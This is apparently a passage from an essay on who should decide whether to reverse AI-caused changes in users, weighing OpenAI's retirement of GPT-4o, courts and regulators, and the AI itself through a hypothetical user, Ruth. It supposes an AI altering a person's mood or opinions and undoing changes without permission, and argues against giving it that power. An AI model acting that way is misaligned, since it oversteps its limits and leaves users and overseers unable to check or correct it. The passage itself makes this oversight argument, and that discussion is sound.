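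The case also shows OpenAI deciding on grounds other than whether the change was good for people. In August it gave way to customer complaints, and in January it cited usage and better alternatives. Neither the number of complaints nor daily usage distinguishes users the model helped from users it harmed. The people most harmfully attached to it might well have used it most and complained loudest. OpenAI may have been right to retire the model, but a checker could not tell that from the reasons it gave.

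A developer's reversal also applies to everyone, whether the change helped or harmed them. With the invented figures for contentment, it would avoid a loss of 9.9 and do harm of 89.1. Withdrawing the cause also may not restore the person. Some users who lost GPT-4o in February were still campaigning in October to get it back. A developer would do better to pay to keep the undo path working and let someone without a financial interest decide when to use it.

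### Public authorities and the AI itself

A court or regulator has no product to sell, can collect records from many patients, and, unlike an individual trustee, could order that a whole town's moods be restored at once. But an official would know very little about Ruth, and might undervalue a life unlike his own, as Dresser says people do when they think about dementia. The power would also be dangerous. If a government could order doctors to restore a man's old opinions because a machine had given him the new ones, it could use that power against any belief it disliked.

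Public authorities are better placed to control the companies. They can require developers to keep undo paths working, set standards for trustees, and hear appeals from people like Ruth. They already take developers to court. According to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT harms children and that the company misleads their parents.

The AI sees Ruth every day and could notice within a week that she had stopped calling her sister, while a trustee might find out only at an annual visit. But the AI is the worst candidate to decide whether to undo the change, because if a mistaken theory of wellbeing led it to change her, it would judge the result a success by the same theory. If it could restore her old mood without anyone's permission, it could also undo good changes, and she would have nobody to appeal to.

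The AI can still help by reporting what it sees. Its reports should go straight to the trustee and describe things that other people can check, such as how often Ruth sees her sister. The trustee should also have other sources, and should not take its silence as a sign that all is well.
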